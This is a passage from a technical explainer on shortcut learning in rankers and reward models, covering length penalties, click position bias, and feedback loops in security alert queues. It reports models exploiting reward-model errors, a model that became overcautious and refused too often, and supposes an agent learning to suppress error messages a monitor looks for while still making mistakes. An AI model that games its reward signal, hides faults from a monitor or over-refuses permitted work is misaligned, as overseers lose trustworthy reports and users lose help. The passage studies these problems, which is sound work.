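|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty worked as intended, but the model also became less accurate on trivia and more confident, which checks of length and multiple-choice accuracy alone would have missed. The same training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The proposed explanation is that hedges add length and reward models already score them lower. At λ = 8, dropping a ten-token hedge reduces the penalty by 0.8 points.

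The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that confidence was the new target. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of these 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Shorter answers might also have lowered accuracy for a reason unrelated to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model relied more on stated confidence. They used one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%.

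Similarly, when Miao and colleagues retested a length penalty, quality still fell late in training, and the language model became excessively cautious and refused too often. Shinoda and colleagues' data contain a smaller example. With GRM as the labeller, the preferred answer had more exclamation marks in 68% of pairs without the length penalty and 59% with it. Yet the language model trained on the pairs labelled with the penalty used an average of 0.66 exclamation marks per answer, up from 0.50 without it. This increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, and it didn't occur with FsfairX as the labeller.

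In this example, the training data improved while the trained model got worse on the same cue. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a mismatch, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. They construct four starting language models and combine each with the same reward model, correction and test set. After training, one improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one replaces the old bias with another without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The test results are identical in all four cases. The tester can tell these cases apart by training a language model with and without the correction, then comparing the quality of the two versions' answers and their use of other cues.

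Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works, none of which reports enough to show that a method removed a bias instead of moving it. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of the works, including two that the reviewers retested. Twelve others reported improvements after training or selection but did not check a full set of other cues.

A fixed test set is less of a problem for an alert queue, because the cases aren't optimized to score highly with the ranker. Substitution can still occur when the team retrains, for example if the ranker shifts weight from a deleted burst to an account lockout. After each correction, the team should therefore recheck the cross-slice AUC for correlated events as well as the corrected one.

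The measured effect of a remedy also depends on which answers are compared. One of the retested methods, a length regression by Huang and colleagues, cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers pooled together. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that compete, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A team that ranks each customer's alerts separately should likewise measure the effect of an event within each customer's queue. Fein and Lamparth co-authored both this retest and the competing correction, so the findings on Huang and colleagues' method need independent confirmation.

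### Position as a shortcut in click data

Search engines often train rankers on clicks, which are easy to collect. But people see the top of a page more often than the bottom, so a document near the top gets more clicks than an equally relevant one further down. A ranker trained on these clicks can learn to favour whatever the previous ranker placed first.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 documents, half shown at the top and half lower down, and half the documents in each place are relevant. The text matches the query in 80% of relevant documents and 20% of the others. Users see every document at the top but only a fifth of those lower down, and they click on every relevant document they see and no others. A document at the top without a match then has a 20% chance of a click, compared with 16% for one lower down with a match.

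| Weight on position | AUC for clicks | AUC for relevance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Greater than the weight on text match | 0.845 | 0.65 |
| Smaller, but above zero | 0.833 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 0.714 | 0.80 |

If developers penalise the weight on position and choose the penalty that gives the best AUC for clicks, the penalty will be too weak to move position below text match. Strengthening it from there would raise the AUC for relevance by 0.15, but developers can see this only with labels that don't depend on position, such as human judgements of relevance or clicks on results shown in random order. The security queue has the same problem, because ordinary AUC there also favours the burst very slightly.

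Developers can also give the ranker each document's position during training, then enter the same position for every document when scoring. This is similar to fixing neurons at their medians. Applied to the burst, this method would leave the connection with its weight of 4.33 and give an AUC of 0.875, as full rebalancing does. A loosely correlated event would be less likely to acquire the burst's weight than if the burst were deleted before training, but an event that accompanies every burst could still acquire part of it.

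Reward models also have a position bias. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option among the four positions in multiple-choice questions and found that results differed by 2% to 28%. Removing the direction that corresponds to position from the activations made the results more even in three of the five models.

### Rankers that shape what they learn from next

A language model trained on a reward model's scores moves towards the reward model's errors. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the trained model close to the original. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02. At that value, if a phrase adds 0.1 to the score and changes nothing else, its odds of appearing rise by a factor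 of e⁵, or about 148. A phrase that began in 10% of answers would end up in 94%. Real training stops well short of this solution but moves in the same direction.

An event ranker would face the same pressure if someone used it as a training target. For example, if a ranker finds faulty steps in an AI agent's runs by looking for error messages, and developers then train the agent to get low scores from it, the agent could learn to stop producing the messages but keep making the mistakes.

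In an ordinary alert queue, the ranker's ordering affects the labels it is later trained on. Suppose analysts open the first 1,500 cases in the learned ranker's queue and the rest are archived as harmless. The analysts find about 848 incidents, all with a burst. In the next round of training, no pair lowers the burst's weight, because every recorded incident has a burst, and the weight keeps growing unless a penalty stops it.

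If the team used 150 of the 1,500 places for cases with the connection but no burst, it would add about 25 such incidents to the next round's training data.
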